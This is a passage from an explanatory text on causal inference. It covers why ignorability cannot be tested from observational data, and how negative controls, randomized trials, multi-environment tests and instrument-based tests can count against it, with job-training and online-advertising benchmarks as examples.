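Gill and Robins count this as a merit, because adopting the framework places no hidden restrictions on the data. It is less comforting for someone deciding whether to take the drug, because the data are also compatible with ignorability in the hidden-severity world, where assuming it makes a harmful drug look useful. They say that predictions about new patients are sound only if the assumptions are plausible on subject-matter grounds.

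*Causal Identification for Complex Functional Longitudinal Studies* (2022) extends the result to treatments and measurements in continuous time. It leaves overlap out of the proof because a lack of overlap limits what can be learned from the data but does not contradict the causal assumptions.

*Non-ignorable Missing Data* (Robins, 2015) calls models of this sort "non-parametric just identified". Such a model gives exactly one answer for every data set and rules no data set out. Robins considers a family of these models that differ in a selection parameter, which measures how strongly a missing outcome affects whether it is missing. In the hospital example, the parameter for Y(0) can be an odds ratio: the odds of recovery without the drug among the treated, divided by the same odds among the untreated. The odds among the untreated are 0.4/0.6. If the odds among the treated are the same, the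 ratio is 1 and ignorability holds for Y(0). In the hidden-severity world they are 0.7/0.3, so the ratio is 3.5. Each value of the ratio determines q, and all values fit the records equally well.

Analysts can obtain a value from the data by assuming a particular shape for the distribution of outcomes, but the value then depends on that shape. Robins advises against making such an assumption because the shape seldom comes from knowledge of the subject.

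### Monty Hall and the host's rule

The same difficulty appears in the Monty Hall puzzle. A car is behind one of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. You pick door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat and asks whether you want to switch to door 2.

Suppose you pick door 1 in the Monty Hall problem and the host opens door 3 to show a goat. Your chance of winning by switching to door 2 depends on the protocol, the rule by which the host decides what to show you. Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, explain that people leave out the protocol when they reason that doors 1 and 2 are now equally likely and there is no point in switching. Suppose the host always opens a door that hides a goat and isn't yours, and flips a coin when he has two to choose from. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he opens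 door 3 only half the time. He is therefore twice as likely to open door 3 when the car is behind door 2, so switching wins two times in three.

If the host instead opens door 3 whenever he can, he will open it whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2, so once he has, switching wins half the time. You see a goat behind door 3 under either rule, but what you should conclude depends on the rule, which you can't see.

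Jaeger (2005), in *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference*, describes the mistake as confusing something being true with someone having observed it. The hospital's assignment mechanism has the same role as the host's rule. When a treated patient recovers, we learn that their Y(1) is a recovery, but the rate of 0.60 covers only the patients whose Y(1) we observed. In the lottery world, these patients are a representative sample of all 1,000. In the hidden-severity world, they are mostly mild cases, and only 45% of all 1,000 patients would recover if everyone took the drug.

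### Coarsening at random

The statisticians Daniel Heitjan and Donald Rubin identified a condition, coarsening at random (CAR), under which an analyst can safely ignore the protocol. An observation often shows only that the truth lies in some set of possibilities, as the open door 3 shows that the car is behind door 1 or door 2. CAR requires the probability of the observation to be the same for every possibility in the set. The coin-flipping host violates CAR because he opens door 3 with probability 1 if the car is behind door 2 and with probability 1/2 if it is behind door 1.

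Ignorability is this condition applied to potential outcomes. The truth about a patient is one of four kinds: recovers either way, rescued by the drug, harmed by it, or recovers neither way. The record "drug, recovered" narrows this down to "either way" or "rescued", so CAR requires those two kinds to have the same probability of treatment. In the same way:

- "drug, not recovered" requires it of "neither way" and "harmed";
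- "no drug, recovered" requires it of "either way" and "harmed";
- "no drug, not recovered" requires it of "neither way" and "rescued".

If all four kinds exist, these requirements together mean that every kind has the same probability of treatment. This is the strong form of ignorability within a group of look-alikes.

Gill, van der Laan and Robins (1997), in *Coarsening at random*, proved that when the complete data can take only finitely many values, coarsening at random (CAR) places "no restriction at all" on the distribution of the observed data. They summarize this as "CAR is everything". The theorem is more general than the recipe for treatments because it also covers much more complicated patterns of missing data, such as a survey in which different people skipped different questions.

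CAR can fit the data perfectly and still hold only under very odd conditions. Suppose a contestant always picks door 1, and the host opens door 2 half the time and door 3 half the time. Grünwald and Halpern show that CAR can then hold only if the car is always behind door 1 or never behind it. If the car is sometimes behind door 2, the host must open door 3 on those occasions, so CAR requires him to open door 3 every time the car is behind door 1. If it is sometimes behind door 3, CAR likewise requires him to open door 2 every time the car is behind door 1, and he can't do both. Anyone who knows that the producers place the car at random can therefore reject CAR, which is why Grünwald and Halpern add a slogan of their own, "sometimes CAR is nothing". But no one could learn how the car is placed from a list of opened doors. In the hospital, ignorability doesn't require anything so strange,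 since it would hold if someone had assigned treatment by flipping a coin.

To defend CAR, an analyst must know something about how the observations came about, as Gill and colleagues also point out. Grünwald and Halpern describe one process that guarantees CAR, in which several sensors each report a different aspect of the truth and one sensor is chosen without regard to what the truth is. A randomized trial works this way, with "drug" as the sensor that reports Y(1) and "no drug" as the one that reports Y(0). CAR is not guaranteed if a doctor looks at the patient before choosing the sensor. Jaeger studied a range of processes and concluded that those in which the sensor is chosen without regard to the truth are arguably the most natural ones that satisfy CAR.

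### When the data can contradict CAR

Cator (2004), in *On the Testability of the CAR Assumption*, found that CAR is sometimes testable when the set of possibilities is infinite. Statisticians had conjectured that it was untestable there, as it is for finite sets. In his main example, each person sees a doctor once during a year, and the doctor can tell whether a disease has started but not when. CAR here means that the date of the visit is independent of the date of onset.

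Consider two shares of the people in the study. Let a be the share who came in the first half of the year and were already ill, and b the share who came in the second half and were still healthy. Everyone in the first category came early and fell ill early, so independence implies

a ≤ P(early visit) · P(early onset)

and likewise

b ≤ P(late visit) · P(late onset)

The product of P(early visit) and P(late visit) is at most 1/4, and so is the product of the two onset probabilities. Under CAR, a·b can therefore be at most 1/16, or 0.0625. If 30% of the people fall into each category, a·b is 0.09, which is above this limit, so CAR is false, perhaps because people came in when they felt ill.

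The test works because the disease doesn't go away. Someone who is ill in March is still ill in October, so results from early and late visits give information about the same dates of onset and can conflict. Nothing similar connects Y(1) and Y(0). Any recovery rate with the drug is compatible with any rate without it, for example 0.60 and 0.40. The recipe above also works for continuous outcomes, so Cator's exception doesn't extend to ignorability.

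The example doesn't depend on dates being continuous either. Cator notes that the 1997 theorem for finite sets allows any set of possibilities to be an observation, while a check-up can only show "already started" or "not yet". Grünwald and Halpern state the theorem without this condition, but they require CAR to hold only for possibilities with positive probability, which is easier to satisfy.

Even for check-ups, a test can reject CAR but cannot verify it. Cator points out that even when visits depend on the onset of disease, the data can still be consistent with visits that are independent of it.

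### The causal hierarchy

The hospital's problem is one case of a general result about causal models. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, consider all systems in which each variable depends on earlier variables and on random background factors. They sort questions about such systems into three levels, following Pearl:

- Observational questions are about what happens when nobody interferes, such as the recovery rate among people who took the drug.
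- Interventional questions are about what would happen if someone set a variable, such as the recovery rate if everyone took the drug. The ATE belongs here.
- Counterfactual questions are about how the same individuals would fare under different treatments, such as how many patients the drug rescues.

Ibeling and Icard prove that, without further assumptions, knowing the full observational distribution is never enough to answer every interventional question, whatever that distribution is.

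Experiments can determine counterfactuals in some exceptional systems, such as those that involve no chance. The causal hierarchy theorem, an earlier result, shows that these exceptions have measure zero, which roughly means that a system picked at random has zero probability of being one. Almost every system is like the drug that rescued 20 patients in 100 and harmed nobody, which no experiment could distinguish from one that rescued 60 and harmed 40.

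Ibeling and Icard call a hypothesis verifiable if there is a series of tests, on larger and larger samples, for which the chance of accepting the hypothesis stays below some fixed limit when it is false and approaches 1 when it is true. They show that the exceptional systems form a "meager" set, which is too sparse to contain any verifiable hypothesis. Therefore, no assumption strong enough to derive all counterfactual answers from experiments is verifiable, even by someone who can run every experiment.

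The abstract extends the conclusion to the assumptions that license causal inference in general, but the theorem is about the step from experiments to counterfactuals. Ignorability belongs to the earlier step, from observations to interventions, where the definition alone is enough to show that it can't be tested. A test that accepts ignorability with a probability approaching 1 in the lottery world must do the same in the hidden-severity world, because the data are the same. But ignorability is false there, so the test wrongly accepts it with a probability approaching 1.

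*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much information about interventions observational data can leave out. It constructs a family of systems with n variables in which a fixed-length description can answer every observational question, but answering the interventional questions takes a number of bits that grows with the square of n. Unlimited observational data does not close this gap. These systems are worst cases, so they don't show how much information is missing in a typical medical study.

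### Doesn't all learning need assumptions?

One reply is that this problem is not unique to ignorability. To predict how next year's patients will fare, the hospital has to assume that they will resemble this year's. Ibeling and Icard compare their own results to the "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning, which show that no method can learn from data without some assumption about where the data come from. If we accept such assumptions in prediction, it seems unfair to object to ignorability.

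The reply is partly correct. Nobody can do without assumptions, and being untestable doesn't make ignorability false or even unlikely. But more data help with prediction in a way that they don't help here. If the hospital's patients are independent draws from one population, then with enough patients it can estimate the recovery rate among drug-takers as precisely as it likes. If that assumption is wrong, perhaps because next year's patients are older, the hospital can discover the mistake from next year's records.

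Neither happens with ignorability. Even with a million patients and the same assumption about sampling, the lottery world and the hidden-severity world will fit the data equally well. Next year's records will also fit both worlds, as long as the doctor keeps deciding in the same way.

Pollsters have the same problem when they assume that people who didn't respond think like similar people who did. Collecting more responses doesn't test this assumption, because it doesn't show what the remaining nonrespondents think.

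The two worlds would still produce different results in a randomized experiment. If the hospital assigned the drug to its next patients by coin flip, the recovery rates in the lottery world would be 0.60 with the drug and 0.40 without it. In the hidden-severity world, each group would be about half mild and half severe, and the rates would be 0.45 with the drug and 0.55 without it. A few hundred patients would be enough to tell which world is the real one. So ignorability is a real claim about the world, but checking it takes a different kind of data or further assumptions.

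### Balance and prediction

Researchers often report that after matching or weighting, their treated and untreated groups had similar ages, incomes and test results. A remaining difference would show that the adjustment had not worked, but this check covers only recorded variables. The hospital's 1,000 patients have identical covariates, so the two groups are perfectly balanced on them in both worlds, even though in the hidden-severity world 80% of the treated are mild cases, compared with 20% of the untreated.

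Adjusting for the propensity score should also balance the covariates it is based on, whether or not ignorability holds.

Balance before any adjustment is more suggestive. If treated and untreated people already resembled each other in thirty recorded traits, something like a lottery may have assigned the treatment. But this inference assumes that whoever assigned it ignored the unrecorded traits as well as the recorded ones. A doctor who ignored age and income but based treatment on each patient's breathing, which was not recorded, could produce the same balance.

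Accurate predictions are not evidence of ignorability either. The best forecast from the hospital's records is a 0.60 chance of recovery for patients who take the drug and 0.40 for those who don't. For new patients of the same doctor, this forecast is equally accurate in both worlds, and so is a forecast that each patient has a 0.5 chance of getting the drug. In the hidden-severity world, the recovery forecast becomes inaccurate only when someone changes who gets the drug.

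In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits in which ink colour always went with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks' answers disagreed with labels based on the digit's shape in 26% of cases. Their accuracy on the unedited pictures had not shown whether a network was using shape or colour.

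This is closer to a failure of overlap than to hidden confounding, because the original pictures never included certain combinations of colour and shape, but the consequence for prediction is the same. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that if two models fit the observations equally well but disagree about interventions, no method that uses only observations can guarantee an error rate below half the models' rate of disagreement. A larger sample does not lower this limit when the missing combinations never occur naturally. To find out what a network was responding to, the researchers had to edit the pictures, and needed an average of 13.6 edits per picture.

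## What outside evidence can count against ignorability?

An analyst cannot test ignorability with the hospital's records alone, but the hospital can add other data, such as a second outcome, results from a small randomized trial or the records of other hospitals. Ignorability and an assumption about the added data together imply something the analyst can check. If the check fails, at least one of the two assumptions is false, and the data usually don't show which.

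### Outcomes the treatment cannot affect

A negative control outcome is an outcome that the treatment cannot affect but that depends on the same confounders as the outcome of interest. If treated and untreated people with the same X differ on it by more than chance would explain, the treatment can't be the cause.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* gives flu vaccination as an example. Observational studies had found that elderly people who got a flu shot were much less likely to die, or to go to hospital with flu or pneumonia, in the following season. People get their shots in the autumn, but flu hardly spreads until winter, so the vaccine should do little before then. In 2006, Jackson and colleagues, who doubted that the benefit could be so large, found that it appeared larger before the flu season than during it. The most likely explanation is that the people who got vaccinated were healthier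 to begin with. The studies therefore overstated the vaccine's benefit, though this doesn't mean the vaccine is useless.

The comparison is convincing because elderly people go into hospital for much the same reasons in November as in January. An older example, from 1959, is weaker. Cornfield and colleagues supported the case that smoking causes lung cancer by reporting that smoking had almost no association with car accidents. The main rival theory, from the statistician R. A. Fisher, was that a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Such a gene probably wouldn't affect driving, so the result would have been the same whether or not the gene existed.

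The hospital could try this too. Suppose the drug takes three days to start working, and the nurses noted which patients could get out of bed on the first day. In the hidden-severity world, the doctor gave the drug to 400 mild and 100 severe cases. Suppose 90% of mild cases and 70% of severe ones could get out of bed that day, with or without the drug.

- Treated: 0.9 × 400 + 0.7 × 100 = 430 out of 500, or 0.86
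- Untreated: 0.9 × 100 + 0.7 × 400 = 370 out of 500, or 0.74

The gap of 0.12 is almost five times its standard error. In the lottery world, the groups would differ only by chance.

The gap is evidence of confounding, but it doesn't measure the bias that the confounding causes. Mild cases make up 80% of the treated and 20% of the untreated, a difference of 0.6. Being mild raises the chance of getting up by 0.2, so the gap is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. But being mild raises the chance of recovery without the drug by 0.5, so the selection bias in recovery is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. An analyst who subtracted 0.12 from the raw difference of +0.20 would get +0.08 and still think that a harmful drug helps.

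A gap can also appear when ignorability holds for the outcome of interest. Suppose severity had no influence on who got the drug, but patients with bad backs were more willing to take it, so that half of the treated and a tenth of the untreated have a bad back. If a bad back lowers the chance of getting out of bed by 0.3 but does not affect recovery, the groups again differ by 0.12 on the first day, even though ignorability holds for recovery.

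### How a confounder can go undetected

The simplest way for the gap to be zero is for the confounder to have no influence on the control outcome. If the nurses had recorded who needed reading glasses, severity would not have affected the outcome, and the gap would have been 0.6 × 0 = 0.

A weak influence can be almost as bad. If 90% of mild cases and 85% of severe ones could get out of bed, the gap would be 0.03, with a standard error of about 0.02. A test at the 5% level would detect it only about 30% of the time, even though the bias in recovery would still be 0.30.

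Two influences can also cancel each other out. If the doctor favours mild cases, and patients with bad backs are more willing to take the drug, the first raises the treated group's rate of getting out of bed by 0.12 relative to the untreated group's, and the second lowers it by 0.12. About 71% of each group gets out of bed, so the check finds no difference, no matter how many patients there are.

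Imbens and Rubin suggest using an earlier value of the outcome as a negative control, such as earnings from the year before the program in a study of job training, because a treatment can't change the past. They caution that researchers usually adjust for the earlier value, which balances it between the treated and untreated groups whether or not ignorability holds.

### Treatments that cannot affect the outcome

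The same idea applies to a negative control exposure, a treatment that cannot affect the outcome but has the same confounders as the real one. In the textbook's example, the father's smoking is the negative control for the mother's smoking during pregnancy. If the mother's smoking harms the fetus directly, it should have a stronger association with the child's later health than the father's does. If the two associations are equally strong, something the parents share, such as income or diet, may explain both.

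Here the researcher adds data on fathers, and assumes that a father's smoking doesn't affect the child and has the same confounders as the mother's. A strong association between the father's smoking and the child's outcome may only mean that the mother breathed in the smoke, and a weak one doesn't rule out confounders that affect the mother alone, such as her health before pregnancy.

### A second group of untreated people

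Suppose 250 of the hospital's untreated patients didn't get the drug because the pharmacy had run out, and the other 250 because the doctor decided against it. Nobody in either group took the drug, so the drug can't explain a difference in recovery between them. The analyst treats being in one of the groups as a pseudo-treatment, which should have zero effect on recovery.

If 55% of the first untreated group recovered and 25% of the second, the two groups contain different kinds of patients, and at most one of them can show how the treated would have fared without the drug. This rejects only the assumption that all three groups are comparable. The combined recovery rate is still 0.40, so ignorability could hold for the untreated as a whole if the differences happened to average out.

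If 40% of each untreated group recovered, both groups could still have been sicker than the treated group to begin with. A second untreated group is therefore most useful when it went untreated for a very different reason than the first, because the same bias is then unlikely to affect both.

### Comparison with a randomized trial

Hidden confounding does not bias a randomized trial, so the hospital could run a small one and compare its result with the estimate from the records. If ignorability holds and the drug has the same average effect in both sets of patients, the two results should differ only by chance.

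The second condition can easily fail. *Combining Experimental and Observational Data to Estimate Treatment Effects* (Athey, Chetty and Imbens, 2020) compares Project STAR, which randomly assigned Tennessee pupils to small or regular classes, with school records from New York. Small classes raised third-grade test scores by 0.181 in the experiment, but in New York pupils in small classes scored 0.087 lower. Adjusting for the recorded covariates did not remove the disagreement.

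New York schools may have put struggling pupils in small classes, which would violate ignorability, or small classes may work differently in New York. Athey and colleagues say the data can't distinguish these explanations, and they assume the first. That is reasonable, since it's hard to see why small classes would harm pupils in New York, but the support comes from an argument about schools rather than from the test. As *Using public clinical trial reports to evaluate observational study methods* (2020) notes, if a treatment's effect varies between people and the two populations don't match, a trial and an observational study can find effects in opposite directions even when the observational method works correctly.

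*Falsification of Internal and External Validity in Observational Studies* (2023) therefore tests both conditions together. When follow-up is incomplete, some patients' outcomes are not yet known. *Benchmarking Observational Studies with Experimental Data under Right-Censoring* (2024) warns that mishandling these patients makes such a test unreliable, because it can easily introduce a new bias.

In *When Is Causal Inference Possible?*, Liu and Xie (2025) propose a simple version of the test. An analyst estimates the ATE from the trial and from the observational data, recalculates the difference between the two estimates on many random resamples, and rejects if the middle 95% of the results does not include zero. They simulated trials of 100 people alongside observational data sets of 2,000, repeating each set-up 1,000 times. When there was no confounding, the test rejected in 5.0% to 5.3%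 of runs, close to the intended 5%.

This shows that the test rarely raises false alarms, but a trial of 100 people has little power to detect moderate confounding. For the patients who chose for themselves, the ATE was +0.10, but the estimate from the records was +0.20. With 50 patients in each arm of a trial, the difference between the trial and observational estimates would have a standard error of about 0.10, and the test would detect the confounding only about one time in six. More observational records would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the trial.

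Liu and Xie also report that the size of the confounder's effect on the outcome does not change the test's power. This result depends on their formula, which fixes the ratios of this effect to the noise and to the recorded covariate's effect, so a stronger confounder always comes with proportionally more noise. If the noise stayed the same, a stronger confounder would usually be easier to detect.

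For a more realistic example, they used 4,165 pupils from Project STAR, of whom 1,498 were in small classes. They drew 200 at random to serve as the trial and turned the rest into a confounded observational data set. From urban and suburban schools, they kept every pupil in a regular class but only the higher-scoring half of those in small classes. From rural and inner-city schools, they kept every pupil in a small class but only the lower-scoring half of those in regular classes.

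| | Effect in the trial sample | Effect in the observational sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| School location left out | 24.65 | 41.39 | Rejected |
| School location included | 25.38 | 29.64 | Not rejected |

Liu and Xie present the second row as the case with no hidden confounding. But the rule they describe selects pupils by test score within each kind of school and favours small classes in both, so comparing pupils in the same kind of school would not remove the bias. If they applied the rule as described, the second row is better evidence that the test can miss a violation of ignorability than that it can confirm ignorability.

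The test also compares only averages. Suppose hidden confounding made the drug look 0.2 too good for men and 0.2 too bad for women. With equal numbers of men and women, the two errors would cancel, and the test would show no difference in the ATE.

### Data from many hospitals

Another kind of test uses no randomized data. Suppose that half of the patients in every hospital are mild cases, and the drug works as it did in the hidden-severity world. Doctors give it to mild cases first, but some hospitals prescribe it more widely than others. Out of every 100 patients, one hospital gives the drug to 20 mild cases, and another gives it to all 50 mild cases and 30 severe ones.

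| | Recovery rate, treated | Recovery rate, untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Treats 20 in 100 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Treats 80 in 100 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

The hospital that prescribes more widely has lower recovery rates among both treated and untreated patients, although its patients are no sicker overall. The additional patients it treats are sicker than the rest of the treated group but less sick than those who remain untreated, so moving them into the treated group lowers the recovery rate in both groups. If ignorability held, and nothing else linked a hospital's prescribing to its patients' health, the recovery rate in each group would not depend on how widely the hospital prescribed.

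*Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2025) turns this into a general test. In each hospital, or "environment", the analyst fits one model to predict treatment and another to predict the outcome. The test then checks whether the coefficients of the two models vary together across environments. It also assumes that the causes of differences in treatment decisions between environments are unrelated to the causes of differences in outcomes.

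This assumption can be hard to believe. Better hospitals may adopt a new drug sooner and also have better nurses, which would link prescribing to recovery across hospitals even without hidden confounding within a hospital. However, the test allows outcomes to differ between environments for reasons unrelated to confounding. Comparing outcomes directly across environments does not allow for such differences, and in the simulations it raised false alarms when they occurred.

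Karlsson and Krijthe ran each simulation 250 times with a 5% significance level. Adding environments improved detection of confounding more than adding people to each environment. Straight-line models caused too many false alarms when the true relationships were curved, while very flexible models made real confounding harder to detect.

They also used records of twins born in the United States between 1989 and 1991, with the state of birth as the environment. The covariates were real, but the researchers simulated the treatment and outcome from five confounders so that they knew how both were generated. When they hid some of the five, their test detected the hidden confounding more often than two existing methods. When all five were in the data, the test rejected ignorability less than 5% of the time.

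The test can still miss a confounder if treatment decisions and the confounder's distribution are the same in every environment, because it relies on variation between environments. It also has less power when there are few environments or many covariates.

### A variable that resembles an instrument

The test in Huber and Kueck (2022), *Testing the identification of causal effects in observational data*, needs only one hospital but requires an extra variable, a suspected instrument. This variable is associated with who gets the treatment and may or may not be connected to the outcome in any other way. The analyst compares people with the same treatment and the same X but different values of the suspected instrument. If ignorability holds and the instrument is valid, their outcomes should not differ.

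In the hidden-severity world, suppose the pharmacy runs short of the drug on alternate days. Well-stocked days and short days each have 250 mild and 250 severe cases. The doctor gives the drug to 240 of the mild cases and 90 of the severe ones on well-stocked days, and to 160 mild and 10 severe cases on short days.

| | Took the drug | Recovered | Did not take it | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
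| Well-stocked days | 330 | 186 (0.56) | 170 | 56 (0.33) |
| Short days | 170 | 114 (0.67) | 330 | 144 (0.44) |

The totals are the same as in the hospital's original table, but treated patients now do better on days when the drug is scarce. The pharmacy's stock doesn't directly affect recovery, but the doctor is choosier on those days, so nearly all the patients who get the drug then are mild cases. If a lottery assigned the drug, the rates would be about 0.60 and 0.40 on both kinds of day.

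Huber and Kueck prove that, under certain conditions, outcomes are unrelated to the suspected instrument in this comparison if and only if the instrument is valid and ignorability holds. The outcome must not affect the other variables, the treatment must not affect the covariates or the instrument, and separate influences must never cancel exactly, a condition called faithfulness. Faithfulness would fail if a shortage of nurses on short days lowered everyone's chance of recovery by 0.107, the unrounded gap in both columns. The test would then pass even though the instrument was invalid and ignorability did not hold.

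A test of the average gap can also miss hidden confounding that cancels out across people. Huber and Kueck ran 1,000 simulations with 50 covariates and a 10% significance level. When hidden confounding pushed in the same direction for everyone, the test rejected 65.7% of the time with 1,000 people and 97.9% with 4,000. When it pushed in opposite directions for different people, the test rejected only 12% to 19% of the time, about as often as when there was no hidden confounding. A second test, which squares the gaps so that they can't cancel, detected hidden confounding in every one of those simulations.

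They applied both tests to 143,410 married American mothers from the 1980 census. The treatment was having a third child, and the outcome was the mother's weeks of work per year. The suspected instrument was whether the first two children were the same sex, since parents who want both a boy and a girl may then have a third. Among similar mothers with the same treatment, those whose first two children were the same sex worked 0.22 weeks more per year, with a p-value of 0.05. The squared test rejected far more strongly.

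Huber and Kueck mostly blame hidden confounding, because they had adjusted only for the parents' ages, the mother's age at her first birth and the father's income. But the test can't distinguish hidden confounding from an invalid instrument, and the instrument could be invalid if, for instance, two children of the same sex are cheaper to bring up than a boy and a girl.

### Does passing a test mean that ignorability holds?

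Some of these papers come close to saying that a failure to reject shows that ignorability holds. Liu and Xie write that it indicates that "the unconfoundedness assumption holds", although elsewhere they say only that the assumption may hold. Karlsson and Krijthe say that an analyst who accepts the null hypothesis should consider the assumptions to hold, but they also warn that their method is not a complete solution.

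A pass should reassure us more if the test was likely to fail under confounding. The weak bed-rest test passes 95% of the time in the lottery world and 70% of the time in the hidden-severity world. If we thought the two worlds equally likely, a pass should raise our probability for the lottery world from 50% to only 58%. A pass on the stronger version, with a gap of 0.12, would nearly rule out the hidden-severity world, but it would be little evidence against confounders that don't affect whether patients can get out of bed.

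One alternative is to reverse the burden of proof and presume that an estimate is biased until the data show otherwise, as regulators presume that a generic drug differs from the original by more than some tolerance. Huber and Kueck sketch such a version of their own test. But Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues (2025), in *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data*, prove that trial data alone can't support such a test for the effect at every value of X when X includes something continuous, such as exact age. If the test wrongly approves a biased estimate at most 5% of the time, it also approves an unbiased one at most 5% of the time.

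Trial data can set a lower bound on the strength of hidden confounding, but not an upper bound. Whatever the trial's size, a large bias could be confined to a range of ages so narrow that the trial probably includes nobody in it.

A large enough trial in the same population can still show that the bias in the ATE is small, because a bias confined to very few people hardly changes the average. A small gap on a negative control can't show this, since a gap of 0.03 in getting out of bed went with a bias of 0.30 in recovery.

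To say more about individual values of X, Fawkes and colleagues assume that the bias changes smoothly with X and use this to calculate ranges for the true effect. They tried the method in 200 simulations with 10 covariates and a trial of 1,000 people, where the smoothness assumption was true by design. Ranges meant to contain the true effect 95% of the time did so 78.5% of the time. In 100 further runs, with covariates from a real trial of an infant health programme and 400 trial participants, the figure was 83.1%.

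## How well do estimates that assume ignorability match randomized experiments?

Researchers have sometimes estimated the same effect twice, once from a randomized experiment and once from observational records, assuming ignorability. The tests described above use one such pair of estimates to look for hidden confounding in a single data set. Across many pairs, how closely the two estimates agree varies a great deal between fields. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) contrasts medicine with online advertising. In medicine, a well-known comparison covering 1985 to 1998 found little evidence that observational estimates differed consistently from randomized ones, but in advertising they often did.

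A mismatch is easiest to interpret when both estimates describe the same treated people, as in the job-training and Facebook studies below. In most medical comparisons, the patients or the details of treatment differ, so two correct estimates can disagree.

### Job training

The economist Robert LaLonde published the best-known comparison in 1986. It used the National Supported Work programme, which provided up to a year of training to Americans with very poor job prospects, including school dropouts, former offenders and former drug addicts. The evaluation randomly assigned people to training or to a control group. LaLonde replaced the randomized controls with people from two national surveys, the CPS and the PSID, to test whether the statistical methods of the time could still reproduce the experimental result.

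In LaLonde's (1986) study of a job training program, estimates that used survey controls mostly failed to match the experimental ones. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2025) reviews the study and the four decades of work that followed it. With the randomized controls, seven regression methods all gave similar estimates: training raised later annual earnings by around $886 for men and $851 for women. With the survey controls, the estimates varied widely and were often large and negative. A model's fit to the data was little help in identifying which estimates were accurate. Models that allowed for hidden differences between trainees and controls came somewhat closer to the experimental results, but their estimates were still scattered.

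Part of the trouble was limited overlap between the trainees and the CPS men. Among the male trainees, 73% had dropped out of high school, compared with 30% of the CPS men, and 17% were married, compared with 71%. The trainees had earned about $3,000 in 1975, and the CPS men about $14,000. A regression based mainly on married men with steady jobs has to extrapolate a long way to predict what an unemployed dropout would earn without training.

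In 1999, the economists Dehejia and Wahba were much more hopeful. They used only men with recorded 1974 earnings, which gave them a second year of earnings to adjust for, and discarded survey members whose propensity scores were lower than any trainee's. The experimental effect in this subset was $1,794, and their estimates came close to it.

Discarding data in this way costs less precision than one might expect. Keeping one CPS man for each of the 185 trainees throws away 99% of the CPS sample. But the standard error is roughly proportional to √(1/185 + 1/15,922) before the cut and √(1/185 + 1/185) after it, so it rises by only about 40%. (Imbens and Xu print 30%.)

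Imbens and Xu reanalysed these data with nine adjustment methods, from plain regression to machine learning. They also trimmed the samples, dropping people who had no counterpart in the other group and matching survey members to trainees one to one. Trimming also removes some trainees, so it changes the experimental effect.

| Survey controls | Experimental effect | Raw difference | Estimates after adjustment |
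|---|---|---|---|
| CPS, full | $1,794 | −$8,497 | All positive, several close to $1,794 |
| CPS, trimmed | $1,911 | +$1,483 | Clustered around $1,911 |
| PSID, full | $1,794 | −$15,204 | From $4 to $2,420 |
| PSID, trimmed | $306 | −$1,505 | All negative |

After trimming made the groups overlap, the choice of method mattered much less. The methods agreed on an effect close to the experimental estimate with the CPS controls, but with the PSID controls they agreed on a negative effect when the experimental estimate was positive. The trimmed PSID samples were so small, though, that chance could explain the gap.

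A test by Imbens and Xu also casts some doubt on the success with the CPS. They used earnings in 1975, before the training, as a negative control outcome (they call this a placebo test) and left them out of the covariates. Every method found a large negative "effect" of training on 1975 earnings, with or without trimming, while the effect in the randomized groups was close to zero. So trainees and survey members who matched on the remaining covariates, including 1974 earnings, were still not comparable.

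This result has two possible explanations. Earnings in 1975 may be the missing confounder, in which case the main analysis could be sound because it adjusts for them. Alternatively, the trainees may have differed in something nobody recorded, such as perseverance, which would also affect their earnings in 1978. We can't determine from the survey data which explanation is right.

Estimates for particular kinds of men were much less accurate than the estimate of the average effect. Across trainees with different covariates, the estimated effects ranged from −$236 to $3,817 in the experiment, but from −$5,667 to $7,102 with the full CPS sample. Errors in opposite directions seem to have cancelled out in the average. In LaLonde's original male sample, which lacks 1974 earnings, most of the modern estimates were negative, although the experimental effect was $886. Imbens and Xu regard the combination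 of Dehejia and Wahba's men with CPS controls as an outlier, yet most later researchers have tested their methods on it.

A researcher with only the survey data would have had a stable estimate near $1,900 and a failed placebo test, and could not have known from those data that the estimate was about right.

### Online advertising

LaLonde's data held only a few facts about each person. Facebook's advertising experiments are a good test of whether richer records would solve the problem, because the company knows so much about its users.

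In these experiments, Facebook randomly divides an advertiser's target audience into a test group, who may see the ad, and a control group, who never do. People in the test group see the ad only if they visit Facebook during the campaign and the ad wins an automated auction, which depends partly on their estimated likelihood of responding. Comparing people in the test group who saw the ad with those who didn't therefore imitates an observational study.

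Comparing the test group with the control group gives an experimental estimate of the effect on the same users. If being in the test group affects people only through the ad, the average effect on those who saw it is the difference in average outcomes between the whole test group and the whole control group, divided by the share of the test group who saw the ad.

People who see an ad tend to spend more time online, where they also shop, and Facebook has often picked them out as likely buyers. Both make the ad look more effective than it is. In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018) compared estimates from methods meant to remove this bias with the results of 15 randomized experiments, which had 500 million observations in total. For half of the experiments, the estimated percentage increase in purchases was off by a factor of three,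 whichever method they used. Most of the errors were overestimates, but some were large underestimates.

They also calculated how much explanatory power an extra covariate would need to remove the bias. For some campaigns, it would need more than all the recorded covariates had together.

A later and much larger study, *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022), used 563 experiments from late 2019 and early 2020. Some experiments tested several versions of a campaign, and counting each version and each outcome separately gave 1,673 comparisons. The researchers had over 5,000 covariates per user, including age, interests, past purchases and Facebook's prediction of how the user would respond to the ad.

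They adjusted for these covariates in two ways. First, they sorted users into 100 bands by propensity score and compared exposed and unexposed users within each band. Second, they used double machine learning, which combines flexible models of who saw the ad and of the outcome. The results are in terms of lift, the ad's effect as a percentage of the response rate the same users would have had without it.

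| Median lift | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity-score bands |
|---|---|---|---|
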